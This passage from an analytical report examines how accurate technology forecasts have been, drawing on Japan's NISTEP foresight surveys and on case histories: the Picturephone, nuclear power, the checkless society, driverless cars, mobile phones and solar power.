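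The assessors were sometimes very generous in grading topics "partly realised". Yokoo lists 13 topics from 1992 that were realised more than five years early, all of them only partly. One was that new energy technology and reductions in waste heat would help to balance the earth's heat budget by 2016. The assessors marked it partly realised in 2009, though it is hard to see why.

The middle grade also makes it hard to compare capability with adoption. The Institute for Future Engineering found that assessors often marked topics about widespread use as partly realised, because a technology's spread depends on social conditions and is hard to judge. A technology that worked but had few users could therefore count towards the 70 per cent.

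The assessors did not compare the forecast dates with the actual ones, because it was sometimes hard to establish the year in which a forecast was realised. The 70 per cent figure is therefore weak evidence that the dates were accurate. It may also overstate the panels' foresight. The government uses the surveys to set research priorities, so officials may have helped some forecasts come true by funding technologies that the panels called important.

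The topics became harder in later surveys, so the fall in full realisation from 28 to 10 per cent does not show that later panels were worse. Short-term forecasts made up about 24 per cent of the first survey's topics but under 2 per cent of the fifth's. Yokoo also found that the share of topics fully realised rises as the years pass, while the share that remains unrealised, roughly 30 per cent, hardly shrinks.

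Realisation rates were relatively high in health, life science, environment and security when partly realised topics were included. Information and communication technology did well even when only fully realised topics were counted, which fits its strong record in the American forecasts of 1967. Transport and energy did poorly. Topics rated less important were realised less often, although importance ratings can change quickly. The science journalist 小岩井 (2026) reported that only one of the five topics rated most important in the twelfth survey had been in the top ten in 2021.

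NISTEP later commissioned a new check of the fifth, sixth and seventh surveys. *Survey on the status of realization of future science and technology* (Institute for Future Engineering, 2022) covered 1,596 topics, including 147 from the fifth survey that assessors had earlier marked as not realised. The researchers first looked for evidence such as press releases and news reports, then sent the topics they could not settle to experts. Specialists in each field made the final judgements. Again, about 70 per cent of the topics were at least partly realised. 黒木 and 横尾 (2023) published the full assessment for NISTEP. The search for outside evidence makes this figure more credible than the earlier one, but the figure still combines full and partial realisation.

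### Why forecasts failed

For each topic that had not come true, the assessors recorded one or more reasons. The examples below come from Yokoo.

| Reason recorded | Forecast that failed | Date forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Technical difficulty | A vaccine against HIV | 2003 |
| Cost | Commercially practical mining of deep-sea minerals | 2006 |
| Social problem | Organ transplants nearly as common in Japan as in Europe and the United States | 2001 |
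| Another technology | Widespread use of high-capacity optical memory cards | 1997 |
| Low demand | Widespread use of electronic newspapers sent by broadcast | 2001 |

Technical difficulty was the most common reason overall that forecasts failed. In medicine and health it accounted for more than three quarters of the failures. Cost was a major obstacle in energy, transport, construction, space and marine technology, and sometimes the most common one. Regulation had no category of its own, but the "social problem" category included forecasts that depended on rules or public consent, such as those on standards for releasing genetically modified organisms and the disposal of high-level nuclear waste.

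These results are only limited evidence against the popular view that forecasters foresee machines correctly and misjudge only the demand for them. If an invention never worked, we can't tell whether people would have bought it. The assessors also gave reasons only for topics they marked as not realised, so a product that worked but sold poorly might be graded "partly realised" and not counted among the failures. The first two surveys had more topics about society, and in those surveys social problems and low demand made up a larger share of the reasons given.

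Some technical forecasts moved later with each survey. In 1977 the panel expected practical ways to prevent the spread of cancer cells by 1993. By 1992 the expected date was 2007 or 2011, depending on which field's experts answered. The ninth survey forecast that the technology would be established by 2023 and in general clinical use by 2032. For more than thirty years, experts kept placing the breakthrough 13 to 22 years ahead.

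Replacement by another technology was especially common in communications and electronics, and it can make a forecast fail even when people get what the forecaster expected them to want. In 1982 the panel predicted that Japan's data network would connect directly with almost every country by 1994, and Yokoo lists this among the successes. In 1992 a panel predicted similar connections by 2004 through ISDN, a digital telephone standard. That forecast failed because it named the technology as well as the service, and another technology arrived.

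### The expected gap between invention and use

Until the eighth survey, experts usually gave one date for each topic, and the topic's wording determined whether that date was for development or use. The eighth survey removed most of the words that made this distinction and asked for two dates instead. One was for "technological realization", when the technical conditions for the desired function would be complete. The other was for "social application", when the technology "becomes possible to utilize in products, services, etc."

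The second date therefore measures availability more than adoption, because a technology could meet the definition with very few users. The closest equivalent among AI milestones is one that requires a system to be on sale.

Even so, the experts expected long delays. The shortest gap between the two dates was 3.5 years, for a search system that would use sensors to work out what a viewer wanted. The longest was 16 years, for electricity generated from differences in ocean temperature. Gaps also varied by field:

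| Field | Expected gap under 5 years | Expected gap of 10 years or more |
|---|---|---|
| Information and communications | Almost 20% of topics | About 10% |
| Life science | None | 70% |

Energy and space also had many topics with gaps of ten years or more, while the social technology field had many with gaps under five. The date of technical feasibility was therefore a poor guide to when the experts expected a technology to be available. They placed 60 per cent of the technical dates between 2011 and 2015, but spread most of the dates for social application across 2011 to 2030.

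The gaps are given in decimals but are only approximate, because experts chose from a list of periods, some ten years long, and NISTEP calculated the medians from their choices.

The ninth survey again asked for both dates. NISTEP's *The 9th Science and Technology Foresight* (2010) put the gap between them at nearly ten years for some medical, hydrogen and nuclear technologies. For the 16 priority topics on non-fossil energy, the gaps ranged from seven to twelve years, with a median of eight. For example, low-cost, large-area thin-film solar cells that convert at least 20 per cent of sunlight had a technical date of 2019 and a social date of 2027. In this survey, the technical date was for anywhere in the world but the social date was for Japan, so some of the gap may be the time a technology takes to reach Japan.

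### What a check of the gap would need

No published study appears to have compared these expected gaps with what happened. The assessment made for the ninth survey did not compare dates, and the later check covered the fifth to seventh surveys, which were run before panels were asked for both dates. NISTEP has usually assessed its forecasts when they were 20 years old, and the eighth survey is now older than that.

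A check would have to separate an error about the invention from an error about the delay that followed. If *t* and *a* are the forecast dates of technical realisation and social application, and *T* and *A* are the actual dates, then:

A − a = (T − t) + [(A − T) − (a − t)]

The left side is the error in the date of use. The first term on the right is the error in the technical date, and the second is the error in the gap. If forecasters predict capability well and adoption badly, the first term should usually be small and the second large.

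One topic from the eighth survey shows why both terms matter. The experts expected technology for turning ordinary body cells into stem cells by about 2015, and its social application by 2029. Shinya Yamanaka's laboratory in Kyoto achieved this with mouse cells in 2006. If that counts as the technical date, their forecast was nine years too late. If social application comes in 2029, the forecast for use will look exactly right only because the experts also underestimated the gap between invention and use by nine years.

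Assessors would need to decide what counts as each event before looking up the dates. This is easy for some topics. The ninth survey forecast that at least 30 per cent of Japanese households would have more than half of their large appliances connected to home networks, with a social date of 2022, and a household survey could check that. Another topic, with a social date of 2024, was a system under which 80 per cent of office work "can be changed into distance work". Assessors would have to decide whether to count the work that people could do remotely or only the work that they did remotely.

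They would also need to include technologies that work but are not yet in use. If a technology first worked in 2015, an assessor at the end of 2026 could observe a gap of eight years but not one of sixteen. Leaving out technologies not yet in use would therefore make the average gap look too short, especially in fields such as energy and life science, where experts expected the longest delays. Statisticians can handle this with survival analysis, which treats the time elapsed so far as a minimum for the eventual gap.

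## Technologies that worked but spread later than forecast

The Japanese assessors could give only a short label, such as cost or low demand, to explain why each forecast failed. Individual cases show how such causes delay a technology and whether anyone could have foreseen them. In the four cases here, well-informed people predicted wide use within a few years or decades, but use fell far short. Some of the technologies worked better than others when the forecasts appeared.

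### The Picturephone

AT&T, which ran most of the American telephone system, opened public Picturephone booths for video calls in 1964 and launched a version for offices and homes in Pittsburgh in 1970. In 1969 Julius Molnar, a senior executive at the company's research arm, predicted in Bell Labs' *The Picture of the Future* that the Picturephone would displace existing means of communication "before the turn of the century". He also expected it to make many shopping and business trips unnecessary, an early version of the forecasts about telework, and thought it might even end the growth of city traffic.

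The equipment worked. It sent 30 frames a second to a 5.5-by-5-inch screen, and Bell's engineers judged the picture as good as a typical home television's. It ran over ordinary telephone cable, with one pair of wires for the voice and two for the picture. Westinghouse, an electrical company, had been trying out 41 sets in Pittsburgh and New York since February 1969, and the engineers reported an enthusiastic response.

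AT&T expected its Picturephone to have 100,000 subscribers by 1975, a million by 1980 and three million by the mid-1980s, according to Invention & Technology's *Sometimes A Dumb Notion*. Digital Trends puts the 1975 forecast at 50,000 sets in 25 cities, but also gives a million for 1980. A year after the launch, Pittsburgh had 33 Picturephones. PhoneArena's *Did you know that Bell (now AT&T) had video telephone service* puts the peak at about 500 subscribers. The project cost $500 million. According to NYU Poly Archives' *The PicturePhone*, the failure surprised the company because its laboratories' inventions had always become successful products.

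Part of the trouble was that subscribers could see only other subscribers. An early customer in Pittsburgh could call at most 32 people by video, and AT&T did not yet offer long-distance video calls. Such a product is worth least to its first buyers because they have the fewest people to call. The Westinghouse trial avoided this problem by giving sets to a group of colleagues, each of whom could call all the others. Their enthusiasm was good evidence that people liked the service once their contacts had it, but not that anyone would pay to be among the first subscribers.

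Bell's engineers expected the first video telephone customers to be large corporations with scattered offices, whose executives already formed a "natural 'community'" and could buy enough sets to call one another. Few corporations bought them, which suggests that most businesses did not think the picture was worth the price, and that the shortage of other users was only part of the problem. Video calls became an everyday habit only decades later, when people could make them over the internet on computers and phones they already owned.

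### Nuclear power

Nuclear power stations were supplying electricity by the late 1950s. Their world output rose almost ninefold between 1970 and 1980, an average of 24 per cent a year, according to a history by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Forecasters in the 1970s therefore knew that the technology worked and could extrapolate from its rapid growth.

The trend did not last. In 1980 the IAEA published a table that put world nuclear capacity in 2000 at between 1,030 and 1,650 gigawatts. Even the low end was nearly three times the actual figure of about 350. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences notes that the US Department of Energy once expected capacity to grow by almost 700 gigawatts between 1990 and 2000, a decade in which American capacity fell slightly.

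Slower growth in electricity demand was one cause. Global Chance, a French energy association, compares official French forecasts of electricity consumption, including those from 1973, with what the country used.

| Year | Forecast made in 1973 (TWh) | Actual use (TWh) | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1975 | 195 | 181 | 8% |
| 1980 | 280 | 249 | 12% |
| 1985 | 400 | 303 | 32% |
| 2000 | 750 | 430 | 74% |

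The error starts small but compounds. Overestimating the annual growth rate by about two percentage points produces a 74 per cent overestimate after 27 years. The American models of the early 1970s that the American Academy charted also all greatly overestimated the country's energy demand in 2000, because they extended trends from years of cheap oil and did not account for the price shocks and savings that followed.

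The oil shocks could easily have misled forecasters about nuclear power. Crude oil had just quadrupled in price when Goodman and Krymm reviewed the forecasts for the IAEA in *Nuclear Power Growth and Fuel Requirements, 1975-2000*. Expensive oil made nuclear power look more attractive, but it also encouraged people to use less energy, which reduced the need for new power stations of any kind. Goodman and Krymm based their estimates of uranium needs on "probable" and "maximum" forecasts of capacity, with no low forecast.

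Lower demand than forecast can't explain the whole shortfall. If the world's electricity use had fallen as far below forecast as France's did, and nuclear power had kept its expected share, capacity in 2000 would have been about 43 per cent below forecast. It was at least 66 per cent below. Much of the rest came from the cost of building. In the United States, construction times and costs rose through the 1970s as regulators required design changes, and they required more after the Three Mile Island accident of 1979. High interest rates made each year of delay expensive. American utilities cancelled 138 reactors that were planned or under construction.

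Solar panels, by contrast, became cheaper as manufacturers made more of them. France did build its reactors, but Global Chance argues that it built more nuclear capacity than it needed. Inflated forecasts of demand led to this overbuilding, so judging the forecasts by the number of reactors built would overstate their accuracy.

### The checkless society

By the mid-1960s the US Federal Reserve was processing about 60 million paper checks a day. Banks had to sort each check and return it to the branch that held the payer's account before the payment was final, and handling checks cost an estimated $3.5 billion a year. Computers seemed to offer an alternative. In 1965 Thomas Watson Jr, the head of IBM, told bankers that electronic transactions might "virtually eliminate the need for cash" in their lifetimes. Two years later Dale Reistad of the American Bankers Association called it "nearly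 inevitable" that banks would have a checkless system by 1980, with a drastic fall in the use of cash soon afterwards.

Check volume kept rising for 15 years after that date. The figures up to 2006 come from *Recent Payment Trends in the United States* (2007), and those for 2024 come from the Federal Reserve's *National Payment Volumes, Top-Line Data (CY 2015-24)*.

| Year | Checks (billions) | Electronic payments, including cards (billions) |
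|---|---|---|
| 1971 | 23.0 | 0.5 |
| 1979 | 32.8 | 5.5 |
| 1995 | 49.5 | 14.7 |
| 2003 | 37.3 | 44.1 |
| 2006 | 30.5 | 62.8 |
| 2024 | 9.2 | 227.4 |

In 2024 checks still made up 17 per cent of noncash payments by value, though only 4 per cent by number. Consumers have moved away from checks more than businesses have, and the Atlanta Fed's *Innovations in Payments Acceptance Play Out in Consumer Check Use* (2025) puts checks at 2.5 per cent of consumer payments. Reistad correctly predicted that check use would decline, but his date was off by more than four decades.

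The forecast of a checkless society was at first wrong about what the technology could do, as well as about its use. Bátiz-Lazo, Haigh and Stearns (2013), in *How the Future Shaped the Past*, show that the idea became conventional wisdom among bankers between 1965 and 1970, when nobody had a system that could deliver it. No pilot project had succeeded on more than a trivial scale.

By 1975 that excuse was weaker. Visa, then called National BankAmericard, launched a debit card that its computers could authorise and clear electronically and that its existing merchants would accept. Fewer than 1 per cent of its member banks issued the card, although about 70 per cent of bankers surveyed in the 1960s had thought that credit cards were the first step towards a cashless society. Bankers had agreed that cash would disappear but not on what would replace it. Large banks wanted private networks that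 they could charge rivals to use, while small banks wanted a shared one. Visa's rules required every participating bank to accept every other bank's card, which did not suit banks that hoped to shut out local competitors.

Meanwhile checks worked, and the banks kept improving them. Machines that read magnetic ink had made sorting much cheaper, so the crisis that was supposed to force a change never came. Check writers also benefited from the delay that bankers complained about, because the money stayed in their accounts and could earn interest until the check cleared, a benefit known as float. Quinn and Roberds (2008) cite an estimate that in 1983 the people using a typical check came out 15 cents ahead, while the payment cost society as a whole 68 cents. McAndrews and Roberds (2000) calculated that the country could save $60 billion to $100 billion a year by switching to other methods. Later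 counts showed that they had assumed far too many checks, so the true saving was probably smaller, but it was still large. The forecasters correctly saw that checks were wasteful, but they did not consider whether the people who chose how to pay bore that waste.

In 1980 the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago published *Electronic Funds Transfer*, subtitled "Revolution Postponed", which noted that check volume was greater than ever. Check printers made a much better forecast in 1995, the year check volume peaked. According to Elon University's collection of old predictions about the internet, they expected the number of checks to fall in the 21st century and were already closing plants. Their forecast covered a much shorter period than Reistad's and went against their own interests.

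### Driverless cars

In 2017, executives of major companies were promising driverless cars within a few years. *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026) lists 20 of their dated predictions. Eighteen were due by the end of 2025, and none of those had come true by then, even late.

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist with 42 years in the field, responded to this optimism on 1 January 2018 by publishing predictions with specific dates, which he promised to score every year until 2050. He objected partly to conclusions people were drawing from the hype, such as the belief that truck drivers' jobs were about to disappear (Brooks, 2022, *Predictions Scorecard, 2022 January 01*). That belief was a forecast of impact that depended on an untested forecast of capability.

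Brooks (2019) dates demonstration and deployment separately. For a robot that can find its way around almost any American home, he gives 2026 as the earliest date for a laboratory demonstration, 2030 for an expensive product and 2035 for an affordable one. For driverless taxis, he defines the stages by which restrictions have been lifted and which cities are served.

| Prediction of January 2018 | No earlier than | Position by 2026 |
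|---|---|---|
| Driverless taxis in one major US city, with fixed stops and limits on weather and hours | 2021 | Companies have run similar services, but with remote human help |
| Such taxis in 10 major cities, using cars that people drive at other times | 2025 | Waymo was in five cities at the end of 2025, with cars used only as taxis |
| Such taxis in 50 of the 100 biggest cities | 2028 | Waymo planned to reach ten by the end of 2026 |
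| Driverless taxis that pick up and drop off anywhere in an area | 2032 | Waymo had a service resembling this in San Francisco by the start of 2025 |
| Electric cars make up 30% of US car sales | 2027 | Under 8.5% in 2025 |

Brooks has a much better record than the executives, but his method helped him. A "no earlier than" prediction is wrong only if the event happens before the given date, so anyone could get a perfect score by making such predictions about impossible machines. There is also a discrepancy in his scorecards. The date in the first row is 2022 in the 2019 scorecard but 2021 in later ones, although Brooks says he has not altered the original predictions.

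Brooks's inconsistent treatment of remote help matters more. He admits that Waymo's San Francisco service "looks and feels like" the taxi he had not expected before 2032, but he does not count it because remote workers help the cars out of trouble. Yet he did count services with remote helpers when he declared in mid-2026, in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, that the fifty-city prediction was safe. If he applied that looser rule throughout, he would have to mark the 2032 prediction as about eight years too pessimistic, or nearly so, since Waymo still chooses some of its stopping places.

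Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, had setbacks in 2026 even as it expanded. In May it pulled back from driving on freeways after safety incidents. On 4 July its cars caused traffic jams for several hours across northern San Francisco as crowds gathered for fireworks. Brooks still expected the company to reach its target of ten cities that year.

A self-driving car that stops whenever it cannot determine how to proceed will injure few people but may block a street, so it can be safe without being reliable. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's cars encountered more than 7,000 dark traffic signals. The cars could treat these as four-way stops, but sometimes sent staff requests to confirm the decision. The requests arrived faster than staff could answer them, and stationary cars blocked busy junctions. Even when engineers have prepared for a situation that is rare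 for any one car, problems can arise when the whole fleet encounters it at once.

Scale also turns rare failures into regular ones. If one ride in 10,000 went wrong, a pilot project giving 100 rides a week would have a failure about once every two years, while a service giving 100,000 would have ten a week. A successful demonstration is therefore weak evidence that a system is ready for wide use.

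Missing capability of this sort caused most of the delay up to 2023. Customers were willing, and companies had money and cars. Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, was the first to run a regular service in the centre of a major American city, but one of its cars dragged a pedestrian who had just been hit by another vehicle. General Motors suspended the service in late 2023 and closed it a year later. The Los Angeles Times' *Excited about AI and self-driving cars?* (2024) describes authorities ordering robotaxis off the streets for causing traffic jams, obstructing emergency crews and sometimes injuring bystanders.

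Since then slow deployment has played a larger part in the delay. One estimate that Brooks quotes gave Waymo about 1,800 cars in August 2025, roughly one for every 140,000 cars in the country. Even with good enough software, a company needs capital, factories, depots and permits to expand. The software may also not be good enough everywhere. When Brooks wrote in January 2026, Waymo had made no promises about cities with regular heavy snow, and that May it pulled back from freeways after safety incidents.

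The remaining delay is also hard to divide between capability and adoption because driverless taxis make economic sense only if they save on drivers' wages, and every remote helper reduces that saving. Brooks believes the cars need help every few miles, though the companies do not publish the figure. If he is right, limited capability will raise the cost per ride, and outsiders will see the result as slow adoption. An executive who promised a robotaxi in a big city by 2020 was wrong about capability by about four years if remote help is acceptable, and by a still-growing margin if it is not.

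### What forecasters could have known

AT&T had the clearest warning. PhoneArena reports that only about 70 people used the Picturephone booths in their first six months, and that AT&T had removed them by 1968, a year before Molnar's prediction. The company could attribute the low use to the price ($16 to $27 for three minutes) or to the inconvenience of going to a booth. It could not have known how businesses would respond to desk sets, but it had no good evidence that they would buy a million of them.

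The obstacles to the checkless society were also visible. Bankers knew that the necessary systems did not exist, and they could see check volumes climbing. They took this growth as a reason to expect the end of checks, because they thought the paper would soon overwhelm the banks. The consultant John Diebold wrote that the cashless society was "no longer an option but a necessity", but even a real need for a replacement does not show when one will arrive.

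Nuclear forecasters had less evidence to work from. Few people in 1970 could have foreseen the oil shocks or the rise in construction costs. But forecasters could have known that growth of 24 per cent a year never lasts, and they should have given wider ranges. Those forecasting in 1980 had less excuse, because the first oil shock was several years old and the Three Mile Island accident had happened.

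Brooks's predictions show that a specialist could see in 2018 that driverless cars would be deployed slowly. He knew that rare situations would cause trouble, but not how many years engineers would need to deal with them. His date for San Francisco was arguably too late, while he was too optimistic about electric cars and about cities setting aside areas for driverless ones.

Most of these forecasts came from people who had something to gain, which is a warning sign. AT&T was selling Picturephones, IBM was selling computers to banks, and the car executives were courting investors. Bátiz-Lazo and colleagues add that a bank that rejected the consensus that checks would disappear risked looking backward, so the forecast spread among people who had little reason to test it. The check printers' gloomy forecast of 1995 fits this pattern, but it is a single example.

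Warning signs are easy to find after a failure. The telephone, whose success Molnar used as his model, also began with few people to call, so a shortage of users is not enough by itself to make a network fail. To learn whether such signs predict delay, researchers would have to look for them both in technologies that spread on time and in those that did not.

We cannot tell from four famous delays how often working technologies spread late, or whether forecasters are usually too early, because case histories tend to cover memorable failures rather than dull successes such as Kahn and Wiener's forecast of business computing. We also cannot tell how much each cause contributed, since we cannot observe what would have happened in the 1970s with cheaper reactors or steadier demand.

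Comparing places that had the same technology at the same time helps separate the effect of its capabilities on adoption from that of other factors. Fully electric cars made up 89 per cent of new car sales in Norway in 2024, but less than 9 per cent in the United States. The cars' capabilities differed far less between the two countries than their share of sales did. Brooks attributes Norway's figure largely to its taxes on buying petrol cars.

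## Technologies that spread faster than forecast

Forecasters underestimated how quickly people would take up the cellular telephone, and energy analysts did the same with solar power. Both technologies spread faster than even their enthusiasts had predicted. AT&T had made the opposite mistake with its previous big invention, the Picturephone, and got a few hundred of the million it expected.

### The mobile phone

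Before cellular networks, all mobile telephones in a city shared one powerful transmitter and a handful of radio channels. Leinster (1984), in *Mobile phones*, reported that New York had 12 channels, several hundred subscribers and a waiting list of at least 2,000 people at the end of 1983. A cellular network divides the city into small areas, or cells, each with a weak transmitter, so people in different cells can use the same channel at once. AT&T described such a system to the American regulator, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), in 1971. The first commercial cellular service in the United States opened in Chicago in October 1983.

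The most quoted forecast is that the United States would have 900,000 cellular users by 2000. RCR Wireless News' *Robust carrier growth, consolidation has kept marketers busy* (2008) puts the actual number at 97 million, and WatersTechnology's *Toward Mobility* puts it at 109 million, perhaps because the counts come from different months. On either count, the forecast was too low by a factor of more than 100.

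The source of the 900,000 figure is uncertain. According to a company history, *AT&T Wireless Services, Inc*, the cable television executive Craig McCaw found it in 1981 in projections that AT&T had filed with the FCC. Sheth and Sisodia, two marketing professors writing in the mid-1990s, credit it to AT&T's research arm, Bell Labs. WatersTechnology credits the consultants McKinsey & Company, working for AT&T in 1980. *When McKinsey told AT&T that smart phones were a small market*, an article in the business newsletter So What?, gives the same number as a worldwide forecast. All four accounts are second-hand. The attribution to AT&T's own filing is the strongest, because it specifies where and when McCaw found the figure.

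Other evidence suggests that AT&T expected more. The company ran a trial in Chicago from 1979 that grew to 2,000 paying customers. Davis, in *Cellular Mobile Telephone Services*, writes that the trial led to a conventional estimate of the market at 2 per cent of the population, which would have been more than 4.5 million Americans. According to a 1999 article reprinted in Hill (2020), *Recapping the first 15 years of cellular*, many early estimates put subscribers below a million by 1990. A forecast for 1990 may have become one for 2000 in the retelling, but that is a guess.

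Forecasts with clearer origins were also far too low. In early 1984 Donald Porter, marketing director of Telephone and Data Systems, predicted "over 2 million subscribers by the end of this century". According to RCR Wireless News, this seemed boastful at the time. The later forecasts in the table come from Leinster, Hill, Tech Monitor and RCR Wireless News' *60 Million Plus People Will Subscribe to Cellular by 2000, EMCI Predicts*. The subscriber counts for 1990 and 1995 come from *Competition in the Mobile Communications Industry* (Anderson, 1995), a government auditor's testimony to Congress.

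| Forecast of US subscribers | When made | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Over 2 million by 2000 (Porter) | Early 1984 | About 100 million |
| Nearly 1 million by 1990, in eight metropolitan areas (Leinster) | August 1984 | 5.3 million nationwide |
| About 40 million by 2000 (the telephone company GTE) | Early 1990s | About 100 million |
| 25 million by 1997 (industry analysts) | 1993 | Over 25 million by February 1995 |
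| 80 million by 2000, including newer digital services (the consultants EMCI) | 1995 | About 100 million |

Forecasters repeatedly raised their numbers and still fell short, although their short-term forecasts were nearly right. Davis cites a 1986 survey of 27 new cellular systems, which had 14 per cent more subscribers after six months than their operators had forecast. Some medium-sized markets were slightly below forecast, but Los Angeles had nearly twice the expected number in its first six months, according to the Los Angeles Times (1990). Results like these would have led an operator to adjust the next year's plan, but not to expect fifty times as many customers by 2000.

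Davis records that AT&T offered in 1979 to build 35 cellular systems covering 70 cities within five years, and that the legal settlement that broke up the company classed cellular as a local service, which gave it to the new regional companies. This complicates the cautionary story people often tell, in which AT&T left the business because of the forecast and had to pay about $12 billion for McCaw's company a decade later. RCR Wireless News supports part of that story, reporting that AT&T chose to let its cellular holdings go. If McCaw saw the 900,000 figure in 1981, it did not deter him.

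### Prices, coverage and new kinds of customer

In 1984 a car phone cost about $2,500 with installation, and the only portable model cost more than $4,000. John Roach, who ran the electronics retailer Tandy, told Leinster that goods other than cars reach the mass market only below $1,000. By the mid-1990s, Sheth and Sisodia report, the cheapest portables cost less than $100, and network operators gave many away to people who signed a service contract.

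Calls became cheaper too, partly for technical reasons. *A Brief History of Mobile Communications* explains that a single cell site could cost as much as a million dollars, mostly for land, towers and other equipment that an operator needed regardless of how many people called. Digital transmission fitted three times as many conversations into the same radio spectrum, which eventually cut the network cost per user to about a third. In 1995 the FCC also auctioned spectrum to new competitors. Until then each area had only two operators, and government auditors had found their prices almost identical in at least two-thirds of areas.

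Falling prices do not explain the first surge, however, because the number of subscribers passed a million in 1987, when the service was still expensive. The industry called these early customers "pent-ups", people who wanted a mobile phone so badly that they would pay almost any price.

Coverage grew quickly at first and then more slowly. By 1985 operators served more than 50 of the largest metropolitan areas, home to over half the population, and by June 1992 every one of the 734 licence areas had at least one working network. Using a phone away from home was harder because operators were slow to agree on how to bill one another's customers, and some blocked visitors in response to fraud. As a result, Americans got true nationwide service only in the late 1990s.

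Prepaid mobile plans, which spread during the 1990s, brought in people who could not get a contract because of their age or credit record. *So What?* credits these plans with much of the growth in poorer regions. They cannot have contributed much to the early growth that exceeded forecasts in the United States, because the country already had more than 25 million subscribers by February 1995.

In countries with few landlines, a mobile phone could be a household's first telephone. The ITU, the United Nations agency for telecommunications, counted about 55 million mobile users worldwide at the end of 1994, one for every 100 people, and saw evidence in some places that mobiles were replacing fixed lines. Sheth and Sisodia cite an estimate that countries launching a cellular service in 1984 had an average income of $14,500 a head, and that those launching one in 1998 would average about $600.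 But average income was a poor guide to demand. In China, where city dwellers earned an average of about $365 in 1992, almost a million people subscribed in a single half-year in the mid-1990s, according to the forecasting company TFI. The buyers came from a small, newly rich urban class. *The Development of Cellular Phones* records that by about 2000 the world had more than 400 million users and was adding over 250,000 a day. These worldwide figures don't affect the American forecast, but they would make the error far larger if McKinsey's supposed forecast was really for the world.

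The forecasters of the early 1980s also had a different product in mind, the car phone, and 900,000 subscribers might have been a reasonable forecast for car phones at $2,500 each. They failed to foresee that the phone would shrink to fit a pocket and cost almost nothing. That was partly an error about capability and cost, but it appears as an error about adoption because people counted subscribers.

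### Solar power

The International Energy Agency publishes an annual *World Energy Outlook* that governments and companies use for planning. For many years its scenarios greatly underestimated solar power. Carbon Brief's *Why solar keeps being underestimated* reports that the agency expected solar capacity to grow by 16 to 32 per cent a year between 1998 and 2010, but it grew by an average of 38 per cent. Growth of 38 per cent a year multiplies capacity by 25 over ten years, while growth at half that rate multiplies it by 5.7.

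By the end of 2017, the world had 402 gigawatts of solar panels and 353 gigawatts of nuclear reactors, according to DW's *Is the IEA underestimating renewables?* (2018). A gigawatt of panels generates much less electricity over a year than a gigawatt of reactors, because of nights and clouds. DW also reports that the International Energy Agency's scenarios had overestimated nuclear power.

The energy researcher Auke Hoekstra drew a well-known chart comparing successive IEA solar scenarios with actual installations. Koomey's *A quick investigation of solar PV projections* explains that each edition's main scenario kept yearly installations roughly constant at their latest level, and the next edition did the same from a new, higher level. Hoekstra asked in pv magazine's *IEA versus the reality of solar PV* (2018) whether the agency's forecasters ever learn.

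An example shows how much this assumption matters. Suppose the world has just installed 100 gigawatts in a year, about as much as in 2017. A forecaster assumes it will install another 100 gigawatts every year, but installations grow by 20 per cent a year.

| Years ahead | Forecast for that year (GW) | Actual for that year (GW) | Forecast total since the start (GW) | Actual total (GW) | Actual total ÷ forecast total |
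|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 120 | 100 | 120 | 1.2 |
| 5 | 100 | 249 | 500 | 893 | 1.8 |
| 10 | 100 | 619 | 1,000 | 3,115 | 3.1 |

For growth at a rate *g* over *n* years, the last column is:

actual ÷ forecast = (1 + g) × [(1 + g)ⁿ − 1] ÷ (g × n)

At 38 per cent growth a year, the ten-year total would be almost nine times the forecast. At 20 per cent, the error after one year is small enough to attribute to a good year, so a forecaster who updates the starting point annually can repeat the mistake for a long time. The early mobile phone forecasts were wrong in much the same way.

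The agency replies that its scenarios are not forecasts. Its main scenario shows where governments' stated policies would lead, and governments later adopted stronger ones. This reasonably explains part of the gap. If a government doubles its subsidy after publication, the extra panels are not evidence that the analysts misjudged the market.

The assumption of fixed policies cannot explain all of the gap between the International Energy Agency's solar forecasts and actual growth. Even with policies fixed, an analyst has to judge how many more panels people will buy as the price falls, and pv magazine USA's *Has the International Energy Agency finally improved at forecasting solar growth* (2020) quotes the agency's description of its model as "designed to replicate how energy markets function". Greenpeace's scenarios are stronger evidence, because Greenpeace was campaigning for much more ambitious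 policies and published the most optimistic scenarios of 2007 to 2010, yet those were also too low. pv magazine also reports on a journal study of every *World Energy Outlook* from 1993 to 2022, which found that the agency's projections of total energy demand were largely accurate but its projections of solar power were far too low.

The scenarios' projections have since risen sharply. The 2021 edition projected 2,550 gigawatts of solar capacity in 2030 under stated policies, and the 2022 edition projected 3,020, an increase of 18 per cent. In *Global renewable capacity is set to grow strongly, driven by solar PV*, the IEA expects solar to provide about 80 per cent of the growth in renewable capacity over the following five years.

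### Forecasting costs with experience curves

Forecasters underestimated how fast solar panels would become cheaper as well as how many people would buy. The two errors are connected through the experience curve, which relates a product's unit cost to the total amount that manufacturers have ever made. In its usual form, Wright's law, the relation is:

cost = a × (cumulative output)⁻ᵇ

Every doubling of cumulative output then cuts the cost by the same percentage, 1 − 2⁻ᵇ, which engineers call the learning rate. The rate for solar panels has been roughly 20 per cent.

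At that learning rate, a 5.7-fold increase in capacity over ten years amounts to 2.5 doublings and cuts the cost by 43 per cent, while a 25-fold increase amounts to 4.6 doublings and cuts it by 65 per cent. An analyst who expects slow growth will therefore expect panels to stay expensive, which seems to justify the forecast of slow growth.

Meng, Way, Verdolini and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing Expert Elicitation and Model-Based Probabilistic Technology Cost Forecasts for the Energy Transition*, compared experts' earlier cost forecasts for six energy technologies with forecasts they produced from simple models, using only data from before each forecast date. Some models extended the trend of cost against cumulative output, and others the trend of cost against time. Both the experts and the models gave ranges, and the models' ranges contained the actual 2019 cost much more often. The models'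 central estimates were also closer to it. But for almost every technology, both the experts and the models underestimated progress.

Way, Ives, Mealy and colleagues (2022), in *Empirically Grounded Technology Forecasts and the Energy Transition*, collected 2,905 projections of how fast the cost of solar installations would fall between 2010 and 2020. The projected falls averaged 2.6 per cent a year and all were below 6 per cent, but the cost fell by about 15 per cent a year. They made their own forecasts with methods they had checked against the past costs of more than 50 technologies, and concluded that a rapid move to clean energy would probably save trillions of dollars compared with staying on fossil fuels. Their paper draws on wider work at Oxford on statistical models of the cost and performance of technologies, which Lafond surveys in *Forecasting Technological Progress*.

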